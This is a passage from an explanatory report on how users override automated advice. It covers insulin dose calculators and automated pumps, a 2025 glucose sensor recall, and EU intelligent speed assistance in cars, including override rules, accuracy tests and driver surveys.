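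If the sensor wrongly reads 65, the correction becomes −1 instead of +2, and the calculator recommends 4 units. Each of the three missing units would have lowered her glucose by 45 mg/dL, so it ends up about 135 mg/dL higher than it should. She may also eat sugar to treat a low she does not have, which raises it further.

The opposite error is more dangerous in the short run. If her glucose is 65 and the sensor reads 200, she takes 7 units instead of 4. The three extra units would lower her glucose by another 135 mg/dL, more than the 110 she was aiming for, so she could lose consciousness unless she notices and eats. Some calculators limit the dose; the prototype in *AIDCare*, for example, keeps it between zero and a set maximum. Such limits would probably not catch either mistake, because 4 and 7 units are both ordinary doses for a meal.

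The calculator's recommendation can also be wrong because it depends on the user's estimate of the food. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites research in which people overestimated 49% of meals with less than 30 g of carbohydrates and underestimated 64% of meals with 60 g or more. If the woman in the example counts her meal as 40 g, the recommendation falls from 7 units to 5.

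*Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients* describes educated and cooperative patients who often entered the wrong amount of carbohydrates into the insulin dose calculator and so received wrong recommendations. After several such experiences, they trusted the calculator less and used it less. Owners of over-sensitive alarms react similarly, but here the device had calculated correctly from a wrong input. Learning to estimate carbohydrates better would help these patients at every meal, not just the one where they override the dose.

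### Equal settings, different doses

Two pumps with identical settings can recommend different doses for the same person. In *Comparison of Insulin Pump Bolus Calculators Reveals Wide Variation in Dose Recommendations*, Buchanan, Zabinsky and Ferrara-Cook (2021) tested three pumps without patients. They programmed each pump with a carbohydrate ratio of 15, a correction factor of 50, a target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of three hours. They delivered a 4-unit dose from each pump, then entered the same glucose values and amounts of food one and two hours later.

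The pumps agreed when no insulin was active and disagreed most when insulin was active and glucose was below target. The table shows their recommendations for 30 g of carbohydrates at a glucose of 75 mg/dL, two hours after the first dose.

| Pump | What it does with active insulin when glucose is below target | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic MiniMed 670G | Ignores it | 1.5 units |
| Tandem t:slim X2 | Subtracts all of it | 0.53 units |
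| Insulet Omnipod | Subtracts only the part that the user took for high glucose | 0.15 to 1.5 units |

A plausible reason for the Omnipod's rule is that insulin taken for food is needed while the food digests, whereas insulin taken for high glucose keeps lowering it. The pumps also estimate active insulin differently. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* explains that the Omnipod calculates a straight-line decline, so a 10-unit dose with a four-hour setting has 5 units left after two hours. The Medtronic and Tandem use curves. Two hours after the 4-unit dose, the Omnipod counted 1.35 units as active, the Medtronic 1 unit and the Tandem 0.97.

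By these rules, all three pumps would recommend 7 units for the woman whose glucose is 200. If the sensor falsely read 65, the Tandem would recommend 4 units and the Medtronic 5. The Omnipod would recommend either 4 or 5, depending on why she had taken the earlier dose. The false reading would therefore reduce the recommended dose by two or three units.

The Tandem's rule also creates a jump in the recommended dose. At 100 mg/dL, the pump ignores active insulin and recommends 2 units for the 30 g. At 99, it can subtract all the active insulin and recommend about 1 unit. No sensor is accurate to 1 mg/dL, so sensor error may determine which dose the user sees. Tandem reduces the problem by asking users whose glucose is between 70 mg/dL and the target whether they want the reduction, but this helps only if they understand what the pump will subtract.

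The experiment covered older pumps and did not measure anyone's glucose, so it can't show which rule works best. It does mean that there is no single "correct dose" to judge an override against. A person who always takes half a unit less than their old pump recommended may be wrong to do the same with a new one. Buchanan and colleagues want manufacturers to publish the full calculation. US guidance on decision-support software raises a similar question about whether users can check the basis of a recommendation.

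### How often users change the recommended dose

Pumps record both the recommended dose and the dose the user chose. In *Self-Management Behaviors in Adults on Insulin Pump Therapy*, Groat, Grando and colleagues (2017) analysed about a month of records from each of 19 adults with older Medtronic pumps, who had used pumps for 11 years on average. On average, participants accepted 85.7% of the recommendations from the pump's dose calculator, took a larger dose 7.4% of the time and took a smaller one 6.9% of the time. They gave 13.0% of their doses without consulting the calculator.

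Participants varied widely around these averages. One changed about half of the recommendations, while eight accepted more than nine in ten. Ten bypassed the calculator for fewer than 5% of their doses, and two did so for about half. When participants used the calculator, they left out their current glucose about a quarter of the time. The calculator could then allow for food but not for high or low glucose, which gave the user a good reason to adjust the result.

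Later figures are similar, although they come from different groups. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 people used a standard calculator and then one that also accounted for whether glucose was rising or falling. The typical participant took 89% of doses exactly as recommended with the standard calculator and 91% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people had mostly been overriding the standard calculator because it ignored the trend, the new one should have reduced overrides more. But the trial was small, and people may follow recommendations more closely in a trial than at home.

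*Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps* reports that users of a diabetes app accepted 569 of 842 suggested doses (68%), reduced 101 (12%) and increased 172 (20%). Glucose did not differ between the changed doses and the accepted ones. The changes may have had no effect, or they may have helped. People probably change a dose when the meal or the day is unusual, and the suggested dose might have given a worse result on those occasions.

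Users' changes can also be small compared with the calculator's own corrections. In 2007, researchers collected records from 396 Deltec Cozmo pumps, a model no longer sold. In the third of users with the lowest average glucose, the calculator added about 4.2 units of insulin a day for high glucose, and users added another 0.56. The calculator subtracted about 1.7 units a day for active insulin and low glucose, and users subtracted another 0.09. In total, the calculator's adjustments were about nine times as large as the users'.

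The users' changes may still be important. A single 4-unit increase once a week would also average about 0.56 units a day, and it could matter a great deal on the day it was made. The comparison also covers only the most successful third of users, and people whose glucose is harder to control may override differently.

We cannot calculate h, the chance that a user overrules a wrong dose, or f, the chance of overruling a right one, from any of these records because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Groat and colleagues also did not collect users' reasons for overriding. We can set a rough upper limit on h if we accept an expert's judgement of how often the calculator's recommendations need changing. *bolus calculator*, a guide for pump users, cites a suggestion by Irl Hirsch of the University of Washington that users may need to override as often as 25% of the time. Groat's participants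 changed about 14% of recommendations. If 25% needed changing, h could not exceed 0.57, even if every change participants made was right. This limit rests on one doctor's estimate for other patients and could be well off for these 19.

The same guide gives exercise as a reason to reduce a dose, sometimes by as much as half, because activity makes insulin work more strongly and the pump has no information about a run planned for the afternoon. In comments collected by T1D Exchange, a US diabetes organization, one user describes halving a recommended dose and taking the rest later, after rechecking their glucose. Another aims for the glucose levels of a person without diabetes and thinks the pump's target is too lenient. This objection is more about preference than about facts, but a lower target brings a greater risk of dangerously low glucose.

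### What automated systems let the user change

In automated insulin delivery, a program uses the sensor's readings to predict glucose levels and adjusts the pump's background insulin every few minutes. Most of these programs use equations from control engineering and adapt some of their parameters to the user. This makes them more flexible than the dose calculator, though they don't necessarily use machine learning.

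The systems still need the user's help at meals. Omnipod's *Bolus Delivery* states that Omnipod 5 users must take action to receive doses for meals, snacks and corrections, whether or not the automation is on. The Omnipod 5 therefore acts on its own for background insulin but only advises on meal doses. Its calculator can also adjust the recommended dose for the glucose trend, and *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that it can raise the dose by up to 30% or cut it by up to 100%. It makes sense for the system to have more freedom to cut than to add, because too much insulin causes harm sooner than too little.

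Users generally can't reject individual small automatic changes to background insulin. They can turn off the automation and run the pump manually, or counteract a change by eating or taking an extra dose. Insulin can't be removed from the body once it has been delivered, so a later override can only compensate for it.

Stony Brook Medicine (June 2023), a New York hospital system, compared the settings on four products: Tandem's Control-IQ, Insulet's Omnipod 5, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G and Beta Bionics' iLet. The table follows that comparison and adds the glucose targets and how users enter meals. Software updates may have changed some details since.

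| | Control-IQ | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G | iLet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background insulin rates | User can change them | Automation ignores the user's rates | Automation ignores the user's rates | No such setting |
| Carbohydrate ratio | User can change it | User can change it | User can change it | No such setting |
| Correction factor | User can change it | User can change it | Automation ignores the user's factor | No such setting |
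| Active insulin time | Fixed at five hours | User can change it | User can change it | No such setting |
| Glucose target (mg/dL) | A range within 112.5–160 | 110–150 | 100, 110 or 120 | 110, 120 or 130 |
| How the user enters a meal | Grams | Grams | Grams | "Usual", "more" or "less" |

Control-IQ allows the most adjustment of the background insulin and the iLet the least. The iLet's only lasting settings are the user's weight and a glucose target, and it has no dose calculator to overrule. Users can't enter a wrong carbohydrate ratio, which removes a common source of error, but a user who knows the dose is too small has few ways to correct it. Choosing "more" for an ordinary breakfast might produce a larger dose, but it could also skew how the system adapts to the user's meal descriptions.

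Changing a pump setting, like correcting an oven's temperature, works better for a persistent error than for a problem with a single meal. A user who lowers the carbohydrate ratio because of one unusually fatty pizza will also receive more insulin at later meals until she changes it back.

### How much users still have to do

Some people rarely take a dose at meals and rely mostly on the automation. Prerana Chatty, Brynn Marks and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia studied 202 people aged 22 or under who gave themselves no more than three doses a day on average. Of these, 127 used Control-IQ and 75 used the Omnipod 5. Close Concerns, a diabetes news company, summarized the results in *Diabetes Care publishes study assessing glycemic outcomes with Control-IQ and Omnipod 5* (2025).

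Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 users both gave themselves only about two doses a day. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. After adjustment for differences between the groups, Control-IQ users were in range 55% of the time and Omnipod 5 users 47%, a difference of almost two hours a day. A common goal is at least 70%, which only 10% of the Control-IQ users and 4% of the Omnipod 5 users reached. For most of these users, neither system came close to making up for the missing mealtime doses.

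Control-IQ gives automatic correction doses, which brought its users' total to 8.6 doses a day. The Omnipod 5 instead corrects by adjusting its background flow of insulin. Omnipod says the device can adjust this flow up to 12 times an hour and deliver up to four times the user's normal rate. Counting doses therefore exaggerates the difference between the two systems.

The comparison also doesn't establish that Control-IQ's algorithm is better. Families and doctors chose the systems rather than being assigned them at random. Control-IQ users had the automation on 81% of the time, against 62% for Omnipod 5 users, and wore working sensors more of the time. The researchers matched 98 participants to reduce such differences, but they suggest that time in automated mode still contributed to the result. For the study of overrides, why the automation was off so often is at least as interesting as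 which algorithm did better. Some users may have switched it off deliberately, while a lost sensor signal could have interrupted it for others.

Simpler meal entries may help people who find it hard to count carbohydrates. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, a 2023 review, describes a randomized trial in which adolescents using the MiniMed 780G either counted carbohydrates or chose one of three fixed amounts. Those who counted spent 80.3% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.5% for those who chose a fixed amount. The difference was about 1.6 hours a day, but the fixed-amount group still exceeded the 70% goal. In another trial, of 165 children and adolescents, those who used the iLet with its "usual, more or less" entries gained 10 percentage points of time in range over 13 weeks compared with standard care.

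Removing meal entries altogether is difficult because a sensor can detect a meal only after glucose has started to rise, and insulin works better when the user takes it before eating. Open-source systems, which people with diabetes and their families built before commercial ones existed, have gone further towards removing these entries. *Fully closed-loop systems* explains that they too began by relying on meal entries, but users asked for more help with the rise after meals. Developers then added frequent small doses and a feature that responds to food nobody has entered. Users of such a system have less to do, but the system has less information besides the sensor's readings.

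### Entering carbohydrates that nobody ate

When a pump gives less insulin than its user wants, she can enter more carbohydrates than she is eating. Users call these entries "fake carbs". This workaround is like overstating a chicken's weight to get a longer oven programme.

The MiniMed 780G reduces a mealtime dose when it predicts that glucose will fall too low, and users can't turn the reduction off. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes associations issued in late 2025, says that this often leaves high glucose after meals undertreated and describes entering extra carbohydrates at the meal as a way around it. For Control-IQ, it advises against relying on fake carbohydrate entries, especially in the system's sleep mode, and recommends manual correction doses instead. This advice does not apply to users in general because it concerns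 pregnancy, when high glucose can harm the baby and doctors aim for tighter limits.

Professional bodies rarely describe a workaround as part of treatment, as they do here. They evidently consider the automatic reduction too cautious for many pregnant women. But it also protects people whose glucose is about to fall, and a false entry removes that protection whether or not the prediction was right.

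In an interview reported in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old German woman describes entering fake carbohydrates when changing her settings hasn't worked. The system then acts as if she still had food to digest and gives insulin more aggressively. She used AndroidAPS, an open-source system with many adjustable settings, so having more settings does not always prevent workarounds. Entering food she hasn't eaten may be simpler than finding out which of several settings is wrong that week.

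There seem to be no published figures on how often people enter false carbohydrates, how much extra insulin they get by doing so, or how often their glucose falls too low afterwards. Pump records can't easily provide these figures, because a false entry looks the same as an entry for a real snack.

The false entry also stays in the record after the meal. A system that models digestion may predict a rise in glucose that never comes and be slow to cut the insulin. A doctor who reads the records will see more carbohydrate than the patient ate and could draw the wrong conclusion about the carbohydrate ratio. The false entry would also affect research on dose changes, since a user who gets a larger dose by exaggerating the meal appears to have accepted the recommendation.

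An explicit override would avoid the problems caused by entering fake carbohydrates to get more insulin. The pump could let the user request more than it recommends, ask for confirmation, cap the increase and record it separately from food. The manufacturer might reasonably fear that more people would then take too much insulin, but people who enter fake carbohydrates can already do so, and the pump has no record that they are doing it.

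### A sensor that read too low

Both the user and the automation rely on the glucose sensor, so a faulty one can cause both to make errors. On 24 November 2025, the US manufacturer Abbott told customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give readings below the true level. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and about half of them had already been used or had expired.

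The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category, on 4 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. In November 2025 the company had counted 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, none of them in the United States. Some of the increase may be due to publicity, because people are more likely to report an old injury after hearing about a recall.

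The FDA's timeline has no entry after 4 February. In April, *FreeStyle Libre 3 Recall* (Singh, 2026) reported complaints from India, with the totals still at 860 injuries and seven deaths.

A falsely low reading can cause harm by prompting responses that would be right if the reading were accurate. FDA warns that the user may eat sugar, or skip or delay a dose. A dose calculator will recommend less insulin, as with the woman whose sensor reads 65. If the sensor controls an automated pump, the pump may also cut the background insulin without anyone's approval.

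Abbott told customers to stop using affected sensors and replaced them free of charge. It also told them to use a blood meter for treatment decisions whenever the sensor's readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. A finger-prick test takes about a minute and does not depend on the sensor, so it can help users reject wrong readings (raising h in the override test) without rejecting right ones (which would raise f). But this works only if something makes the user suspicious enough to do the test.

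### Why the symptom check can fail

Symptoms are often a poor guide to glucose. Tiredness, confusion and feeling unwell can accompany both high and low levels, so the symptoms of dangerously high glucose may seem to confirm a falsely low reading. Many people who have had diabetes for years no longer feel the early signs of low glucose, so feeling fine when the sensor shows 60 mg/dL gives them no reason to doubt it.

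A lawsuit illustrates how this could happen. According to McCune Law Group, which filed the suit, a 68-year-old Californian's sensor displayed 68 mg/dL on 17 November 2025 when his glucose was 551. The complaint says that he ate sugar in response and died after cardiac arrest. These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet. If they are accurate, he died a week before Abbott's announcement and had no particular reason to doubt the sensor. Abbott's November count of deaths included none in the United States, so it can't have included him.

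Feeling well is weak evidence against a low reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people whose glucose is truly low feel no symptoms, compared with 80% of people with a falsely low reading. On a good sensor, where 1% of low readings are false, a low reading without symptoms still has a 98% chance of being right. On a defective sensor, where half of low readings are false, that chance falls to about 33%. Before the recall, users had no way of knowing which sensor they were wearing, so they could not tell how much to trust a low reading when they felt well.

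People with diabetes also learn to treat low glucose at once, because waiting can leave them too confused to treat it. A user woken at 3 am by a low-glucose alarm is likely to drink juice before checking the reading with a meter. This habit is usually right, but it leads to a commission error when the sensor reading is falsely low.

"Expectations" offer little protection if they come from the same device. Someone whose sensor has read low for four days may expect low readings, and may have reduced their insulin to match. Participants in the heating experiment had a similar problem when their app gave a false electricity price as the reason for the cold room. A moderately wrong reading can be harder to notice than an extreme one. If a sensor shows 120 when the true value is 220, no alarm sounds and the user has no reason to check. This is an omission error, and it can do real damage if it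 continues for days.

The recall instructions called for a blood test, but some users may not have a working meter within reach. The Libre 3 reader contains one, but many people read the sensor with a phone, and test strips expire. The product had also encouraged people to give up blood tests. FDA describes the sensors as intended to replace those tests for most treatment decisions, and this convenience is a large part of their appeal.

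A user can also end up worse off even when a check catches a sensor's error. *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, a story in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice that relays NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to the emergency department several times because her sensor warned of low glucose. A finger-prick test there showed a normal level. She now relies on finger-prick tests but is afraid to go out in case her glucose drops.

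The reports can't show how often users caught the error. The public totals don't show whether users followed the reading, noticed a mismatch or used a meter, and they don't separate users' decisions from those an automated pump made for them. The injuries and deaths were reported as associated with the fault, which doesn't prove that the fault caused them. The reports also don't give a reliable rate of harm. Roughly 1.5 million US sensors had expired or been used by November. If all of them had been worn, 57 reports would be about one for every 26,000 sensors, but many injuries go unreported and not every sensor from the line was necessarily faulty.

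To estimate h, researchers would need to know how many people received a seriously wrong reading and how many of them rejected it. Someone who distrusted a reading of 65, checked it with a finger prick, saw 200 and took the right dose had no injury to report. The totals therefore include many of the cases where the check failed or came too late, but almost none where it worked.

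## Speed limit assistance in European cars

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit, compares it with the car's speed, and warns the driver or reduces the engine's power when the car is going too fast. A driver who doubts the limit shown on the dashboard can often check it against the next sign, whereas someone who doubts a glucose sensor needs a blood test. EU law has required ISA in new types of vehicle since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, and it specifies in detail how a driver can override the system.

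The RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* said in 2024 that ISA was not mandatory in the United Kingdom, contrary to what trade reports often say, but that manufacturers were unlikely to remove it from British cars. In 2025 the consumer organisation Which? also reported that the UK had yet to adopt the EU's rules. Much of the evidence on ISA nevertheless comes from British roads and drivers.

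### How the car works out the limit

A camera films the road ahead, and software finds speed limit signs and reads the numbers on them, usually with a model trained on pictures of signs. Satellite positioning also locates the car on a digital map of speed limits. The camera can read temporary roadworks signs that are missing from the map, and the map can supply the limit when a lorry hides a sign or when a sign marks the edge of a town without giving a number.

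The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed rules. It describes this combination as the state of the art but does not require it. When the sources disagree, a real sign with a number on it should take precedence. If the system can't determine the limit, it may display an assumed one with a question mark beside it.

Maps and cameras each have their own typical errors. *Is technology ruining new cars?*, a 2025 Which? article by Passingham, mentions maps that are out of date and cameras that pick up signs meant for a parallel road. Some cameras read an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50, or a weight limit of "3 t" as 30. One brand that was new to the UK had not set up its car to recognise the British national speed limit sign.

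If the car displays a speed limit of 30 where the actual limit is 50, a driver doing 45 gets a false alarm. If it displays 50 where the limit is 30, the same driver gets no warning and may make an omission error by taking the silence to mean that 45 is legal.

### Four ways to tell the driver

Manufacturers can choose between three kinds of warning and a function that controls the speed.

| Form | What happens when the car exceeds the displayed limit | Longest duration |
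|---|---|---|
| Light and sound | The display flashes within 1.5 seconds, and a sound follows if the car is still speeding | 5 seconds of sound |
| Light and pedal signal | The display flashes in the same way, then the accelerator vibrates or becomes harder to press | 12 seconds of pedal signal |
| Pedal resistance alone | The accelerator becomes harder to press within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Speed control | The car starts to reduce power within 1.5 seconds, and may also brake | Until the driver overrides it or the speed falls |

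The sound or pedal signal in the first two forms starts after six seconds at a steady speed just over the limit, or after three seconds at 30% or more over. The regulation caps how long each warning lasts to avoid annoying drivers.

A car that only warns is an advisory device, while one with speed control is an acting device with a veto.

### Pressing through and switching off

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) states that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. When ISA controls the car's speed, the driver can override the limit by a deliberate action such as pressing the accelerator harder. Manufacturers must not require drivers to press the pedal all the way down to do this, although drivers can choose that stricter setting.

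After an override, speed control resumes automatically when the car slows to the limit, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the speed limit drops. A driver who speeds up to avoid a hazard or finish overtaking therefore gets speed control back soon afterwards.

In cars that warn with a sound or a pedal signal, manufacturers may provide a button that ends a single warning. They may also let the driver keep the flashing light but turn off the sound or pedal signal. Manufacturers do not have to offer either option, so in some cars the only way to stop a repeated false warning is to switch off the whole warning function.

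Drivers must be able to switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA), and it must come back on the next time the car starts. It may stay off until someone has opened the driver's door, so restarting a stalled engine need not bring the warnings back. Turning ISA back on must take no more actions than turning it off.

This default works somewhat like the hush button on a smoke alarm, because protection returns by itself, but the interval is much less predictable because it depends on the length of the trip. A driver who switches ISA off loses ten minutes of warnings on a trip to the shops, or a full day of them on a drive across France. A driver who never wants ISA has to switch it off at every start, about 730 times a year for someone who makes two trips a day.

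The European Commission lets drivers override intelligent speed assistance (ISA) because speed limit signs may be missing, damaged or misplaced. It treats ISA as a "best-effort" aid, and the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit. Under the rules, ISA should not have to interpret signs better than an average human driver.

A driver may press the accelerator to override the limit because the displayed limit is wrong, or because it is right and the driver wants to speed anyway. The pedal input is the same in both cases, a complication that hardly arises with an oven or a glucose sensor. Deliberate speeding resembles turning up a thermostat against one's own schedule, except that other people share the danger and the law prohibits it.

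### Right on 91% of the road, wrong at a quarter of the changes

To gain approval, a car must display the correct limit over at least 90% of a 400 km test drive, and over at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. Urban roads, motorways and other non-urban roads must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be driven in darkness. The manufacturer and the testers agree on the route beforehand.

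Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, published a test of speed limit displays in June 2026. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its staff drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles on varied roads. They measured accuracy over distance, as the EU does, but also recorded whether the display was correct each time the limit changed.

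| Car | Correct over distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the testers ignored delays of up to two seconds. Slightly late readings therefore do not explain the lower scores.

Both scores can be accurate because an error at a sign may last only a short distance. Suppose a 100 km route has 40 changes of limit, and the car gets 10 of them wrong for 0.9 km each. It displays the wrong limit for 9 km, so it scores 91% by distance. It is right at 30 of the 40 changes, so it scores 75% by event.

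If D is the share of distance that was correct and E the share of changes, and if every error began at a real change, then

average length of an error ÷ average distance between changes = (1 − D) ÷ (1 − E)

For the MG this comes to 0.087 ÷ 0.257, or about 34%, so the typical error lasted about a third of the usual distance between speed limit changes. Either the car picked up the right limit before the next change, or the errors fell on short stretches. The ratio is about 16 or 17% for the BMW and about 12% for the Tesla. These estimates are rough because a camera can also pick up a false limit where the limit hasn't changed.

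Auto Express wrote in its headline that the technology fails 25% of the time, but the MG was wrong at about 25% of speed limit changes and over less than 9% of the distance. The share of changes is probably a better guide to annoyance, because drivers experience errors one by one. The share of distance better indicates how long the car gives wrong information. Neither figure gives extra weight to dangerous places, such as the first few hundred metres of a village where the limit drops from 60 to 30 mph.

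The choice of score also changes how harmful errors must be to justify switching the system off. By the MG's distance score, an error must do more than about 10.5 times as much harm as losing a correct output. By its event score, the threshold is 2.9 times. For the BMW, the thresholds are about 61 times by distance and 9.3 times by event. A driver who would have kept to the limit anyway loses little by giving up correct outputs, so even fairly minor errors could justify switching off.

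Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that systems should probably identify at least 90% of speed limit changes correctly. By that standard, the BMW would just pass and the other two cars would fail. He also thinks the size of the errors should count. When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW was often much further off. Larger errors are not necessarily worse for the driver, since a reading of 80 mph on a residential street is easier to reject than a reading of 40 mph where the limit is 30.

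All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Al-Ani suggests filtering out such values. A filter would be easy to add, but it would not catch a 5 mph sign that the camera misreads as 50. These errors matter more when adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed automatically, follows the displayed limit, because the car may brake or accelerate sharply before the driver notices the number.

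A test of three cars on British roads can't establish how accurate intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is across Europe. The approval rules concern EU roads, and a camera set up mainly for continental signs may do worse in Britain. But the results reveal a weakness in the EU's measure, because on any road a car can make many short errors and still pass. Euro NCAP, a car safety rating body, began checking how accurately cars identify speed limits on ordinary roads in 2026, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

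### Careful drivers hear mostly false warnings

Nearly every warning is false for a driver who always keeps to the true speed limit, because such a driver can exceed the displayed limit only when it is too low.

The same car's speed warnings can seem nearly useless to a careful driver and fairly reliable to one who often speeds. If half of the 10 errors on the invented route with 40 changes give a limit that is too low, a careful driver who drifts over the limit once gets one correct warning and up to five false ones, so up to about 83% are false. Someone who speeds 20 times on that route gets 20 correct warnings and roughly the same five false ones, so about 20% are false.

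The false warnings therefore most affect the people who need ISA least. If they switch it off, safety may suffer little. But drivers who often speed may also consider themselves careful, and a driver who has missed a sign can easily mistake a correct warning for a false one.

### What drivers report switching off

Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Among those whose cars had speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least some of the time, and most of those who did felt they didn't need it. The share was 42% for lane-keeping assistance, and half of those who turned it off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Overall, 54% turned off at least one of the five main assistance features at least some of the time.

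Brake, a British road safety charity, got a much lower figure from an online survey of 2,016 drivers two months later. When asked "Have you switched off any of these safety features?", 10.9% of drivers named intelligent speed assistance, and 65% said they had switched off none of them.

Most of the gap seems to come from the choice of denominator. Brake's 10.9% represents 167 people, which implies a total of about 1,530. That closely matches the number of respondents who reported having at least one of the listed features, so it includes many people without speed assistance. Only about 650 seem to have had it, which would mean that roughly a quarter of owners had switched it off.

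Brake's figure of a quarter is still well below Which?'s 46%. Which? counted people who switch the feature off "at least some of the time". Someone who turned it off once last year might answer no to Brake's question, or might think it asks about turning the feature off permanently. People may also understand "speed assistance" differently. Over a third of Brake's respondents thought their car had it, at a time when many cars on British roads predated the EU's requirement, so some may have been thinking of an ordinary speed limiter. In some older cars, a feature also stays off once the driver turns it off.

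Brake asked the 167 people for their reasons and let them give several. The most common was annoyance (43.5%), followed by the belief that the feature wouldn't make them safer (31.3%), while 13.8% didn't understand what it did. The listed reasons didn't include wrong speed limits, although these could have caused the annoyance. Al-Ani told Auto Express that inaccuracy is "exactly why" people switch ISA off. These surveys give only indirect support for that, and Which? found that the usual reason was a lack of need.

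A survey also can't show whether switching the system off was a mistake. To judge that, researchers would need to know the limit the car displayed, the actual limit, and how fast the person drove afterwards. A driver who switched off a system that kept reading signs from a parallel road, and then drove at the legal speed, lost little. That driver would give the same survey answer as one who switched it off to drive at 45 in a 30 zone.

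### Records and trials

Better data should exist, because the European Commission's regulation requires manufacturers to report how much driving people do with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on and off, and how much they do while observing or overriding the speed limit it has determined. Approval authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. The Commission does not appear to have published them. The regulation also called for an assessment of the different forms of feedback by the end of 2025.

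These ratios would show whether drivers who get a sound switch the assistance off more than drivers who feel the pedal stiffen, which the surveys can't show. They would not give h, the chance that a driver overrules a wrong limit, or f, the chance that a driver overrules a right one, because the manufacturers report overrides of the *perceived* limit, which may be wrong. Separating corrections from ordinary speeding would require a sample of journeys with video of the signs.

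Earlier trials measured speeding and mostly found that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) reduced it. The largest took place in four Swedish towns and cities between 1999 and 2002. Several thousand people drove with different versions for more than a year. Speeding violations fell with every version, according to the summary in *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The protocol also describes an American trial in which frequent speeders volunteered to drive with a warning that came on at 8 mph over the limit. They exceeded that threshold much less while the warning was active.

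*Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) drew on 13 commercial fleets and found that most of those using active ISA, in which the vehicle intervenes, considered it effective against speeding. Employers have a financial interest in fewer fines and better insurance scores, and they can tell staff to leave the system on, whereas private owners decide for themselves.

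The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads, argued in its response to the draft regulation that studies had repeatedly found advisory-only ISA ineffective. The Swedish and American trial results conflict with this claim. They suggest that warnings can work, at least on people who have agreed to take part in a trial. A plausible explanation is that warnings help while drivers leave them on, but many drivers outside a trial will turn them off.

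### The argument over the beep

ETSC objects mainly to the option of light and sound. It cited a 2020 study in which drivers rated sound the most annoying feedback, and a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, that found drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system with audible warnings. The 90% figure is a prediction about a system most people had not yet used, and it is far higher than the shares that British drivers later reported.

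ETSC prefers a system that cuts power at the speed limit but lets the driver override it. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types*, ETSC says such systems could reduce road deaths by 20% and blames industry pressure for the weaker option. About 19,900 people died on EU roads in 2024 (ETSC, 2026), so a 20% reduction would save nearly 4,000 lives a year once every vehicle had the system. If the estimate assumes that nobody switches the system off, and a quarter of drivers do, the figure falls to about 3,000. It would fall further if those drivers are the ones who speed most.

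Some of ISA's critics want the same change. Euro NCAP's technical director, Richard Schram, told Passingham that he hoped the "unacceptable audible warnings" would be overturned. A stiffer pedal is silent, so passengers need not notice it, and pushing against it is easier than finding a menu on a touchscreen. But a false limit does more harm when the car acts on it. A driver can ignore a mistaken beep on a motorway but has to react if the car starts to slow down in fast traffic.

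Al-Ani also told Passingham that insurers look for the safest car, which may be one that intervenes early, while drivers want few false interventions. Better sensors and local testing can ease this conflict, but adjusting the intervention threshold alone just trades false alarms for misses.

Drivers are less opposed to ISA than the switching-off figures suggest. In Brake's survey, 66.9% wanted it to be mandatory in new UK cars, and 52.1% wanted it in their next car. However, 56.4% thought drivers should be able to choose which safety features to use, while 43.6% wanted no off switch. The EU's compromise, which makes ISA compulsory but lets drivers switch it off, is close to what those majorities wanted, though the survey did not ask whether it should come back on every time the car starts.

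Information may persuade some people to leave intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on. *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (Road Safety Knowledge Centre, 2025) reports that a leaflet and an animation designed by University of Sheffield researchers improved people's intentions towards using ISA for at least a month. Drivers the researchers interviewed also stressed the importance of accurate speed limits and an override, which information can't provide. It is unknown whether the improved intentions would last after repeated false warnings.

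### A US test for cars that need not have it

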